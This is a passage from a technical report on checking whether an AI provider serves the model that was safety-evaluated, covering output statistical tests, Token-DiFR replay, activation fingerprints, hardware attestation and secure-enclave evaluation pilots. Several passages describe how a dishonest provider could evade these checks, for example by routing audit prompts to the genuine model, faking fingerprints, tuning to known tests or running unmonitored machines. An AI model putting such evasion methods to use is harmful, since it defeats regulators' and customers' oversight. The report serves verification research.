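| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
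| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently lead to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to trace an API answer back to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (its name for a safety report) gives scores for several variants and categories of harmful content. The card refers to the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but an API customer can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. Nothing in the card links that snapshot to either name, so an auditor who queries the snapshot can't determine whether the published scores apply to it. OpenAI's usage policies don't help either, because they cover the whole service and not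 a particular version.

Anthropic is the partial exception. It reports that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, and it gives that snapshot a fixed name. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but not every figure describes the released model. Customers must also take Anthropic's word that the named snapshot produced the answer they received, because Anthropic supplies the model name in the API response.

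The scorecard's zeros concern public evidence. A company may keep an exact internal record of which configuration it tested and when it changed each filter. Customers cannot see that record, but the European Commission could ask for it. The scorecard therefore does not show that regulators cannot trace evaluations, or that any company served something different from what it tested.

### Do providers choose not to provide the link?

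Abraham and Bucknall infer that the gap comes mainly from what providers choose to expose, not from a fundamental technical limit. Their best evidence is Replicate, which identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version months later. According to the scorecard paper, the evaluator can then verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested.

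That overstates what the hash proves, because, like a hash of M's weights, it identifies a version but not what Replicate's chips actually loaded. There is also an exception for some "official models" that Replicate maintains with their creators, as announced in Replicate's *Official models* (2025). Customers can use these without specifying a version. The example request for an image model in Replicate's *Official models* documentation contains only the owner and the model's name.

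The inference is convincing for disclosure. OpenAI could have printed the snapshot's name in the GPT-5 system card, and any provider could publish the dates when it changes its filters. A provider might have good reason to keep a filter's details secret, since they could help people evade it, but the dates would reveal little. A host can also disclose numerical precision, as Together AI does.

The inference is weaker for verification, where an outsider wants proof that the provider's statement is true. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest model attestation, but they say that using it at commercial scale would need hardware support, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI. A large provider's router, prompts and filters may also change separately from the weights, so a hash of the weights would cover only one part of the configuration. Providers could name what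 they tested almost immediately, but proving that they still serve it is harder, and Replicate has not solved that problem.

### Contract terms that restrict testing

An outsider who cannot trace an evaluation could try repeating it, or compare the model's answers statistically over time to look for changes. The provider's terms of service may restrict such testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, although only Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

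The count of six therefore depends partly on how the clauses are interpreted, and an academic with no competing product may face little risk. But companies do enforce such clauses. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in the summer of 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. The Commission needs this protection less, because its power to evaluate models comes from the AI Act, not from a customer contract.

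### When a change should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation

Laws and codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term. The European guidelines' one-third rule for modifications by other companies does not help with a new system prompt or filter. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- A *capability trigger* applies if a model's benchmark scores shift by more than a set amount, if its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or if it gains a dangerous capability. The provider would have to evaluate the model again in full.
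- A *drift trigger* applies if the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies if the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as its prompts, filters, tools, routing or computing budget for each answer. The provider would have to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

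If M's developer removed a safety filter, the component trigger would apply immediately, even if no one had yet noticed a difference. If M then refused far fewer harmful requests, the capability trigger would also apply. But if the extra training that takes M over the European threshold barely changed its answers and test scores, neither of the behavioural triggers would apply. The component trigger would not apply either, because the proposed list of components does not include the weights. Compute reporting would therefore still be needed alongside the triggers.

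Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might optimise for whichever tests the rules use. A developer could adjust M until its answers to the official prompts looked the same as before, while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Replacing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would make this harder but not impossible. The numerical limits are undecided, and they offer theirs only as illustrations. A low limit would burden providers over trivial changes, while a high one would let a series of small changes pass.

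The component trigger avoids the problem of optimising for tests because it depends on what the provider changed, not on how the model scored. But outsiders cannot directly see the prompts, filters and routing. They would rely on the provider to report its own changes, and it could hide one by leaving it out of the log.

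## Identifying a served model from its outputs

An outsider who doubts a provider's change log can look for evidence in the model's answers. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, and two models usually assign different enough probabilities that their text differs measurably, even when readers can't see the difference. The simplest tests need only samples of text. More sensitive tests need a trusted copy of the model to calculate how probable each answer was, and the most sensitive also need the random seed that the provider used.

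### Comparing samples of text

A model normally picks its tokens partly at random and answers the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor can't tell whether two models are the same by comparing one answer from each. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead collect many answers from a reference model and from the API, then use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

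The test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

P is the reference model's distribution of answers and Q is the API's. The answers y and y′ come from P, z and z′ come from Q, and all four respond to the same prompt. E denotes an average. The kernel k is a function that measures how similar two strings are. Gao and colleagues prefer a kernel that counts the positions at which both strings have the same token or character. The statistic is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the API set, minus twice the average between the two.

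Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also agree at 20 on average, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they agree at only 17, it is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. Chance can push the value above zero, so the auditor repeatedly draws both sets of answers from the reference model and computes the statistic each time. If the API's value exceeds nearly all of these, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

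A kernel that counted only identical answers would detect any difference between two output distributions with enough samples, but a small sample of long answers may contain no duplicates. Counting the positions where two answers match extracts more information from a few answers, although two different distributions could in principle still score zero.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models altered by watermarking or quantisation, which means it detected a typical altered model about three times in four. Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run by rounding its weights to fewer bits. The test also detected nearly every swap of one model for another, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

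Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies and serving four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and half precision, and 11 met that standard. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The outputs of its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited hosts, and its endpoints passed, but the researchers say they shared nothing with any host before publication.

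This early result covers models and services that have since changed, so it is poor evidence about any host today. It also does not show what caused each difference. A flagged host might have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its sampling code.

An auditor can test a closed model for changes without seeing its weights by using the API's own earlier answers in place of the reference model. For M, the evaluators could save several hundred answers on the day of their evaluation, and anyone could later test whether the service still gives similar answers. The test would show whether something had changed, but not whether it was the weights or the serving software.

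Later work made this kind of monitoring cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for "border inputs", prompts at which a tiny change to a model greatly alters the distribution of its outputs. Monitoring only those prompts cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used to detect a single step of fine-tuning. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools an AI agent chooses instead of the text it writes.

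*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from the distribution of its one-token answers. This works because models have characteristic biases, for example when asked for a random number. Designers usually want such fingerprints to survive fine-tuning so that they can recognise a modified model. But a verifier who wants to know whether a model has changed since its evaluation needs a test whose result changes when the model is modified.

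### Ranking answers with a reference model

Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt about ten times, and a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and route those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once. This is possible because the auditor has a trusted copy of the model, which generates 100 answers to the same prompt and can also score every answer.

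The score comes from the copy's ranking of possible next tokens. If the API's answer uses the copy's most likely token at some position, that token has rank 1, and a less expected token has a higher rank. The auditor averages the logarithm of the ranks over the whole answer, then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

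U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local answers, so the values of r over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API serves a cruder model that picks less expected tokens, the values should cluster near 1.

To measure the departure from an even spread, the auditor sorts the n values and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

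ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would fall if the values were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the API's answers are too typical or too surprising for the claimed model.

Zhu and colleagues tested providers that substitute another model for some share of requests, and averaged the test's power over shares from 0 to 100%. Average power was 0.64 for a 4-bit version of a small Llama model and 0.39 for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma. For the 8-bit version of Gemma it was 0.05, no better than the test's false alarm rate. Hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safeguards were much easier to detect, with average power above 0.85 in every case. This suggests that output tests can detect some changes to a model's configuration as well as to its weights.

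When the researchers tried the method on live services, the MMD test flagged one host's Mistral model every time, while the rank test rarely did. The host had been dropping a space at the start of each answer, and restoring it cut the MMD test's rejection rate from 100% to 21%. A difference that hardly matters can therefore greatly raise the rejection rate of a test that compares strings.

More importantly, honest providers choose their own default temperatures, penalties for repeated words and system prompts, often without documenting them, and each choice changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether an answer could have come from any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the claimed model. After calibration to tolerate the same range, the earlier MMD and rank tests had zero power to detect a provider that substituted another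 model for 10% of 200 requests. The company is promoting a rival method and used adapted versions of the older tests. But any auditor who allows for more variation among honest providers also has to accept some dishonest changes.

API-TAIL scores each answer by how surprising it is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token t, s is the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the expected surprise under the model's own probabilities at that position, and σ² is the variance. The auditor chooses the single temperature that brings the average score z closest to zero, which compensates for changes that affect every answer. A substituted model should still produce some answers with very high scores, so the auditor counts the answers scoring above 3 and compares the count with a limit set using honest configurations.

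API-TAIL's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 live endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, which used ordinary user requests, it never detected an older release of Alibaba's Qwen model served on the developer's own platform, though it detected the same release 69% of the time when another host served it. An auditor who gets a clean result cannot know which of these cases applies.

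### Why the same model can give different answers

A verifier with M's weights could try replay, which means repeating the provider's computation and checking whether the results match exactly. This would remove the uncertainty about random sampling if both sides used the same seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. But the same weights, prompt and seed do not always produce the same text.

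Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is processing at once. A tiny difference can change which token is most likely, and every later token then depends on the changed text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that He and the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers, even though they set the model to always pick the most likely token.

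Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab also found a partial remedy. Repeated runs on the same hardware and software give identical results if the calculation routines always add numbers in the same order, however many requests the chip is handling. A verifier could then require an exact match. But a large provider may use several types of chip and update its software often, so Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that tolerates small numerical differences.

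### Token-DiFR

Their method is Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It works as follows:

1. The provider and verifier agree on the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed.
2. At each position, the provider's model calculates a logit for every possible token, which is a raw score that is higher for likelier tokens. The software generates a random number for each token from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the logit and outputs the token with the highest sum. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.
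3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. From the same seed it generates the same noise, and it works out which token it would have chosen at each position.
4. The verifier subtracts the sum for the provider's claimed token from the sum for its own token. The difference is zero if they chose the same token.
5. It clips large differences to a maximum, so that a few extreme values do not dominate.
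6. It averages the clipped differences over many tokens and compares the average with a cut-off calibrated on honest runs.

In symbols, the score for one token is:

score = min[(ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T·g(c)), Δmax]

Here v is the verifier's token, c is the claimed token, ℓ is the logit, g is the Gumbel noise, T is the temperature and Δmax is the maximum. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, the temperature is 1 and the maximum is 1:

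| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Sum | Score if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.00 | −0.10 | 1.90 | 0.02 |
| no | 1.50 | 0.42 | 1.92 | 0 |
| maybe | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.42) |

The verifier would choose "no". If the provider claims "yes", the score is only 0.02, because the two sums are so close that an honest provider's rounding could have reversed their order. Rounding could hardly explain a claim of "maybe". Without the seed, none of the three answers would be suspicious, since the model gives them probabilities of about 56%, 34% and 9%. The seed makes the test sensitive because it leaves an honest provider only one or two plausible tokens at most positions.

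The verifier can process the finished text in a single pass, which in practice is three to five times faster than generating it again one token at a time. The provider sends only the text and the seed.

### How much text Token-DiFR needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that typically, though not in every set-up, over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier. The match rate was about 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it ranged from nearly 100% when the provider and verifier used the same chips and software to 95% when the provider used different inference software.

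A match rate is a crude measure, because a 4-bit version of the Llama model still matched the verifier on 92% of tokens. The average score better distinguishes the 4-bit version from the claimed model, at 0.04 versus 0.00 to two decimal places.

The researchers measured detection with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch of text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit weights it was above 0.999 with 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A verifier who will accept few false accusations needs a stricter measure, so the researchers also calculated AUC using only cut-offs that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested, it was:

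| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The key-value cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and rounding it to 8 bits changes the model's behaviour much less than rounding the weights to 4 bits. The test needed about 10,000 tokens to detect the cache rounding reliably, and it never detected the small change in temperature.

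Mixed hardware largely caused that failure. The researchers had pooled honest runs on two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H200, and the differences between the chips were as large as the effect of the temperature change. When provider and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes. For the two smaller models, mixing hardware made almost no difference.

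The honest range also depends on a judgement about which configurations count as honest. The alternative inference software produced differences about as large as the 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main pool. If they had counted it as honest, the 8-bit cache would have been harder to detect. A regulator would also have to decide which configurations are acceptable, probably by listing them in advance.

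Token-DiFR is harder to evade than tests that ignore the seed. In one experiment, researchers served a 4-bit model and adjusted its temperature until the average probability of its answers matched the original model's. A test based on that average did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

Few public services let customers set the random seed in a way they can reproduce. An auditor can instead set the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, replaying about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the original model, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much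 of the difference. A dishonest provider could serve the right model only when a customer asks for zero temperature, so this method is better at finding mistakes than deliberate cheating.

### Activation fingerprints

A slightly altered model usually picks the same next token as the original, so a verifier can learn little about the underlying calculation from tokens alone. It can learn much more from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates on the way to each token. A provider could record a compressed version of the activations, called a fingerprint, and send it with the answer. The verifier would run the same text through its own copy of the model and compare fingerprints.

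In TOPLOC, a scheme by Ong and colleagues (2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations from the model's final hidden layer and their positions. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the full list of activations, a, by a random matrix P that both sides generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to as few as two while roughly preserving the distances between different lists. The verifier does the same with its own activations, â, and measures the distance:

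d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. The provider and verifier need to share only the seed for the matrix, not a sampling seed. In the hardest test, where the cache was 8-bit and the provider and verifier used different chips, it needed 7.25 bytes of fingerprint per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

In both schemes, a fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with a model. The developer could generate an answer with a modified version of M that has no safeguards, run that answer through the real M, and send the resulting activations as the fingerprint. The verifier would run M over the same text and get the same activations, although M never wrote the answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability"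 rather than of authentic generation.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that this trick removes the usual motive for cheating, because a provider who swaps in a cheaper model to save money would still have to run the expensive one. But the provider may still save money, since processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it. The argument also does not apply to a developer who wants to hide what a model can do and is willing to pay for it. To catch such a developer, a verifier also needs Token-DiFR, which checks whether M would have chosen those tokens with that seed. The provider must also commit to the seed before generating the answer. Otherwise it could try many seeds on a short answer until one fit.

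### Using these tests to enforce rules

Most experiments with these methods used open models, whose weights anyone can download, but M's developer would probably refuse to give its weights to a regulator. One solution is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have inspected. The cluster would hold M's weights, replay sampled answers and release only the result. The verifier would first check that the weights in the cluster have the same hash as the weights the evaluators tested. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the infrastructure that verification still lacks.

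Developers have their own reason to build something similar. An attacker who controls a company's servers could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, and the hidden data would change which tokens the model appears to choose. Rinberg and colleagues propose replaying answers on a separate, isolated server to catch this, and estimate that it would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. The same server would catch bugs, and a regulator could also use a version that it and the developer had both inspected.

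The cluster would have to reproduce the developer's sampling software as well as its weights. Some sampling software doesn't use Gumbel noise and needs a different version of the test. Many providers also speed up inference with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to verify this but have not tested it. Their method requires the provider to record how it chose each token.

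If the developer's 20,000 chips and the trusted cluster's chips were all of one type and ran identical calculation routines, the verifier could require exact matches instead of debating cut-offs. If the developer used chips of different types, it would have to record which type produced each answer, or the verifier would have to accept a wider range of results as legitimate.

Replay also depends on which answers the verifier gets to check. If the developer sends 1% of requests to another model, a random sample of 300 requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Averaging over all 300 would hide a single substituted answer, so the verifier would have to judge each answer separately. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about three answers from the claimed model would also fail. The verifier would need longer answers, a stricter cut-off or a second test of each answer that fails.

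The calculation assumes the sample comes from a complete record. A developer that compiles the record itself could leave out the requests it sent elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-hashing device would make this harder, because the developer could not alter the record afterwards. The record would also have to include requests from the developer's own staff, or the test would cover only the public service.

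Even a complete record of M's answers might not reveal a missing safety filter. If the filter works separately from the model and blocks one request in a thousand, removing it leaves the other 999 answers unchanged. The verifier would have to replay the filter's decisions too, or send requests that the filter should block. Ristea and Mavroudis also warn about tuning a model to pass known tests. This risk is serious when the verifier only samples text, but less serious when it replays ordinary traffic, because the provider would have to imitate M on everything its customers ask.

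Even a perfect match would not test the property or completeness claims. An over-trained M would still match its own copy in the trusted cluster, and the presence of a second model would not change M's answers.

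## Hardware attestation of the weights and code being run

To replay M's answers, a verifier needs a second copy of M and a complete record of the developer's server outputs. Hardware attestation instead collects evidence from the chips serving M while they run it. The chips sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded, and this statement can include a hash of M's weights if the software supports it.

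### From a key in the chip to a register of hashes

The process has six steps. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google, the non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, explains most of them.

1. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
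2. Secure boot restricts what the chip can run when it starts. It admits only system software (the firmware and operating system) that an approved party has signed.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing control to it, and the hardware records the results. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The last measured layer is the program that runs the model. As it loads the weights, it hashes them too.
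5. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs a report containing the nonce, the measurements and the weight hash.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce. It compares the measurements with those of software it has approved, then looks for the weight hash in a register of evaluated models.

In step 3, the hardware combines the measurements into a single value, which it updates each time new software loads:

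m′ = H(m ‖ H(x))

H is the hash function, x is the next piece of software, m is the old value, m′ is the new one, and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to this value but can't reset it without restarting the machine, so a malicious program that loads late can't remove the trace of its own loading.

Step 4 is the easiest to overlook. A standard chip report covers firmware and code, but it covers the weights only if the measured code hashes them and adds the hash to the report. Otherwise, the report from M's server would show that the correct inference program was running but not which weights the operator had given it, since one program can serve many different models. The verifier therefore has to read the measured code to confirm that it hashes all the weights and that nothing can change them afterwards.

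Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a badly specified hashing scheme could give two very different models the same hash, even if nobody has broken the hash function. This might happen if the code hashes the weights too early in the loading process, or if the scheme doesn't specify the order of the values.

A verifier also needs to know which software produces which measurement. Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and so the same measurement. If the operator has substituted other software, one honest person can expose the substitution by compiling the published code and reporting that the measurement differs.

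The nonce in step 5 stops an operator from reusing an old report. But an operator could still obtain a genuine report from a server running the attested software and then answer customers from another machine. To prevent this, the attested software creates a new pair of encryption keys each time it starts, and the signed report includes the public key. Customers encrypt their requests with that key, so only the attested server can read them.

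Each report describes the machine at a single moment. Hardware often lets its owner switch secure boot off, so an operator could pass the check and then restart the machine with different software. Baker and colleagues suggest removing that option through a firmware update, or requesting reports at random times. They also suggest that a verifier who doesn't trust the vendor could take over the vendor's usual job of approving system software.

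### Hashing M and its variants

Assuming that M uses all its parameters on every token, it has 10^11 of them, which take up 200 GB at two bytes each. A server that reads and hashes 2 GB per second needs 100 seconds to hash them. It does this only when it loads the weights, so a server that restarts once a week would spend less than 0.02% of its time on hashing.

Eight processes could each hash 25 GB and finish in 12.5 seconds, but the server would then have to combine the eight hashes. The register must specify how to divide and order the weights, or two untampered servers running the same weights could report different hashes for M.

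A hash can't show how similar two files are, because changing one bit of M alters it as completely as replacing M with another model. Other changes affect the product without altering the hash of M's weights at all:

| Change | Hash of M's weights | What the verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to one byte each | New | A rule on quantised copies |
| A short fine-tune that edits the weights | New | A rule on later training |
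| A fine-tune stored as a separate adapter file | Same | Hashes of every file the program loads |
| A new system prompt | Same | A hash of the prompt |
| Removing a filter from the measured program | Same | The program's own measurement, which changes |
| Removing a filter that runs on another server | Same | A report from that server |

The register therefore needs a rule for which variants count as M. The strictest rule treats every new hash as a new model that evaluators must test before anyone serves it. This is safe, but expensive for a developer that serves M at several levels of precision on different chips. A looser rule could accept a quantised copy if measured code made it from the registered weights with a fixed, public conversion program. Evaluators would then have to test the conversion's effects, but not every copy it produced.

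*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes secure audit trails that record each change to a model. A verifier could use these to check whether one model derives from another with only a few changes. This matters because developers often modify a model after giving it to outside evaluators and before releasing it. But even a brief fine-tune can undo a model's safety training, so it would be reasonable to require a new evaluation after any training, however short.

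Under the European guidelines, M remains the same model after its developer trains it further, so the register would need several entries for one model in any case.

Signed model provenance, meaning signed claims bound to a file's hash, can record how the entries relate to each other. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* divides the claims into training claims, such as the datasets, code and settings used to make the model, and release claims, such as the file format and security scan results. A gate checks the claims before a company uses the file, then admits, quarantines or blocks it. This is a position paper with a plan for testing but no results so far.

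A signature shows who made a claim and which file it describes, but not whether the claim is true. M's developer could sign a false token count. The paper's list of training claims also includes the chip type and the run's start and end times. It omits total compute, so a regulator enforcing a compute threshold would have to add that claim.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data secret, which attestation alone doesn't do, by running software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE, or secure enclave, is an isolated part of a machine whose memory the hardware encrypts with a temporary key. The machine's operator still controls the power and network, but the operator's software can't read what is inside the TEE.

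This lets two parties who don't trust each other run a joint computation. M's developer could put encrypted weights into a TEE, and an evaluator could add secret test questions. Both would check the signed report before releasing the keys to their data, and the TEE would return only the agreed result. According to Trask and colleagues, the operator and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break these guarantees.

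A developer may also want to hide its inference code, but the evaluator needs to know that the code won't leak the questions. Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code, while software in the TEE ensures that the redacted parts call only functions from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator never learns exactly how the hidden code works, but has good reason to believe it can't send the questions anywhere.

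Scher and Thiergart use the same mechanism to connect a model's evaluation with its training and deployment. A TEE hashes the weights and the code that runs them, then signs the result with the chip's private key. An inspector can compare the signed hashes from different occasions. If the hash of the model's weights was the same at the end of a verified training run, during the evaluation and on the public servers, the inspector would know that all three involved the same weights. The inspector could compare hashes without a TEE, but the developer could fake them more easily.

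Large models complicate this because one TEE has to extend across many GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so M's weights alone need three. Scher and Thiergart reported in November 2024 that confidential computing on the H100 worked only with a single GPU. The GPU also has its own key and measurements, separate from those of the main processor. Gloria Z explains that the GPU and main processor can encrypt their connection and include both sets of evidence in one report.

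### Two pilots and a commercial service

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried a confidential evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how staff ran a model in a TEE on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Both organisations first worked with mock versions of the model and the test data, then reviewed and approved the code before the real run. The whole process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the data, run the test and return the result.

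OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that its pilot used public assets and did not protect either side's real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and the test data were five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. The institutions spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, and the pilot was set up to study that process.

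Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) reported a second pilot on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outside evaluators tested a proprietary Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their questions. Some questions came from an unpublished part of a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and others from Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

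Google owned the model and operated the cloud that hosted the trusted execution environment (TEE), so the evaluators depended on the chip makers to keep their questions from Google. The pilot aimed to stop test questions from leaking into later training, not to identify the public product. A signed report from the evaluation can't by itself show what runs behind Google's public service. Showing that would require the public servers to produce reports with the same weight hash.

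*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol that lets ordinary users check whether they are interacting with a model that passed an audit. An auditor and a developer load the model, the audit code and the test data into trusted execution environments (TEEs), run the benchmark, and publish the signed results in a public registry that users can consult. The prototype used Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, so it tested whether the protocol works but not whether a company would entrust a secret model to it.

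Cohere, a Canadian AI company, already sells Model Vault Encrypted, a service with hardware attestation. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, software on the customer's side checks the evidence from the processor and GPU before it sends any data, and refuses to connect if a measurement differs from the published policy. Each answer comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's own software can check.

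Customers still have to trust several parties:

- *The processor's manufacturer*, either AMD or Intel. In the Intel version, an Intel service also examines the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. Intel offers further proof that this service ran unmodified code, but that proof depends on Intel's own enclaves.
- *Nvidia*, which made the GPU and runs the service that compares its firmware with the expected values.
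- *The code inside the TEE*, which can read the customer's data. Cohere wrote it, but says that the source is open and that anyone can rebuild it to check the measurements.

Cohere's service also shows why step 4 matters. Its documentation lists the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the inference workload and the container policy among the things the service measures, but not the model's weights. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* adds that the measurements cover a read-only file system, so they cover the weights if the weights are stored there. If the program fetches the weights from elsewhere, a customer would have to check the source code to see whether it verifies their hash.

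According to the same page, the green shield in Cohere's app only displays a status and doesn't prove which environment served a particular request. That proof comes from the check on the customer's side. A regulator should likewise ask for signed reports and examine them itself, instead of relying on the developer's badge or dashboard.

### Configuration outside the measured code

Settings such as feature flags and environment variables can change what a program does without changing its hash. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, and reports that the security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized them when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system.

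The obvious remedy is to measure the settings as well. The company Tinfoil includes a configuration file in its launch measurement, and the first program to run enforces the file's requirements. For M, such a file could list the hidden prompt, the filters, the sampling settings and the expected weight hash. But if the developer changed a word of the prompt, the measurement would change, and the regulator would have to approve the new value.

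Measured code could instead hash the current prompt and record each change in a log that the operator can't edit. The developer could then keep changing the prompt without asking for approval, and the regulator would see when it changed. The log would be much better evidence than the developer's own reports for applying Abraham and Bucknall's "component trigger".

Any part of a system that runs on another server, such as a filter or router, needs its own attestation, and a web search tool may belong to a company that offers none. In an example from Gloria Z, a user runs an AI agent in an attested TEE, but the agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The attestation report accurately describes the agent's software but gives no information about the model that writes its answers.

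The operator could also start a second virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring, and the first machine's report would still be correct. Attestation can therefore establish what a particular virtual machine ran, but ruling out other work requires adding up receipts from the whole data centre.

### Vendors, operators and older chips

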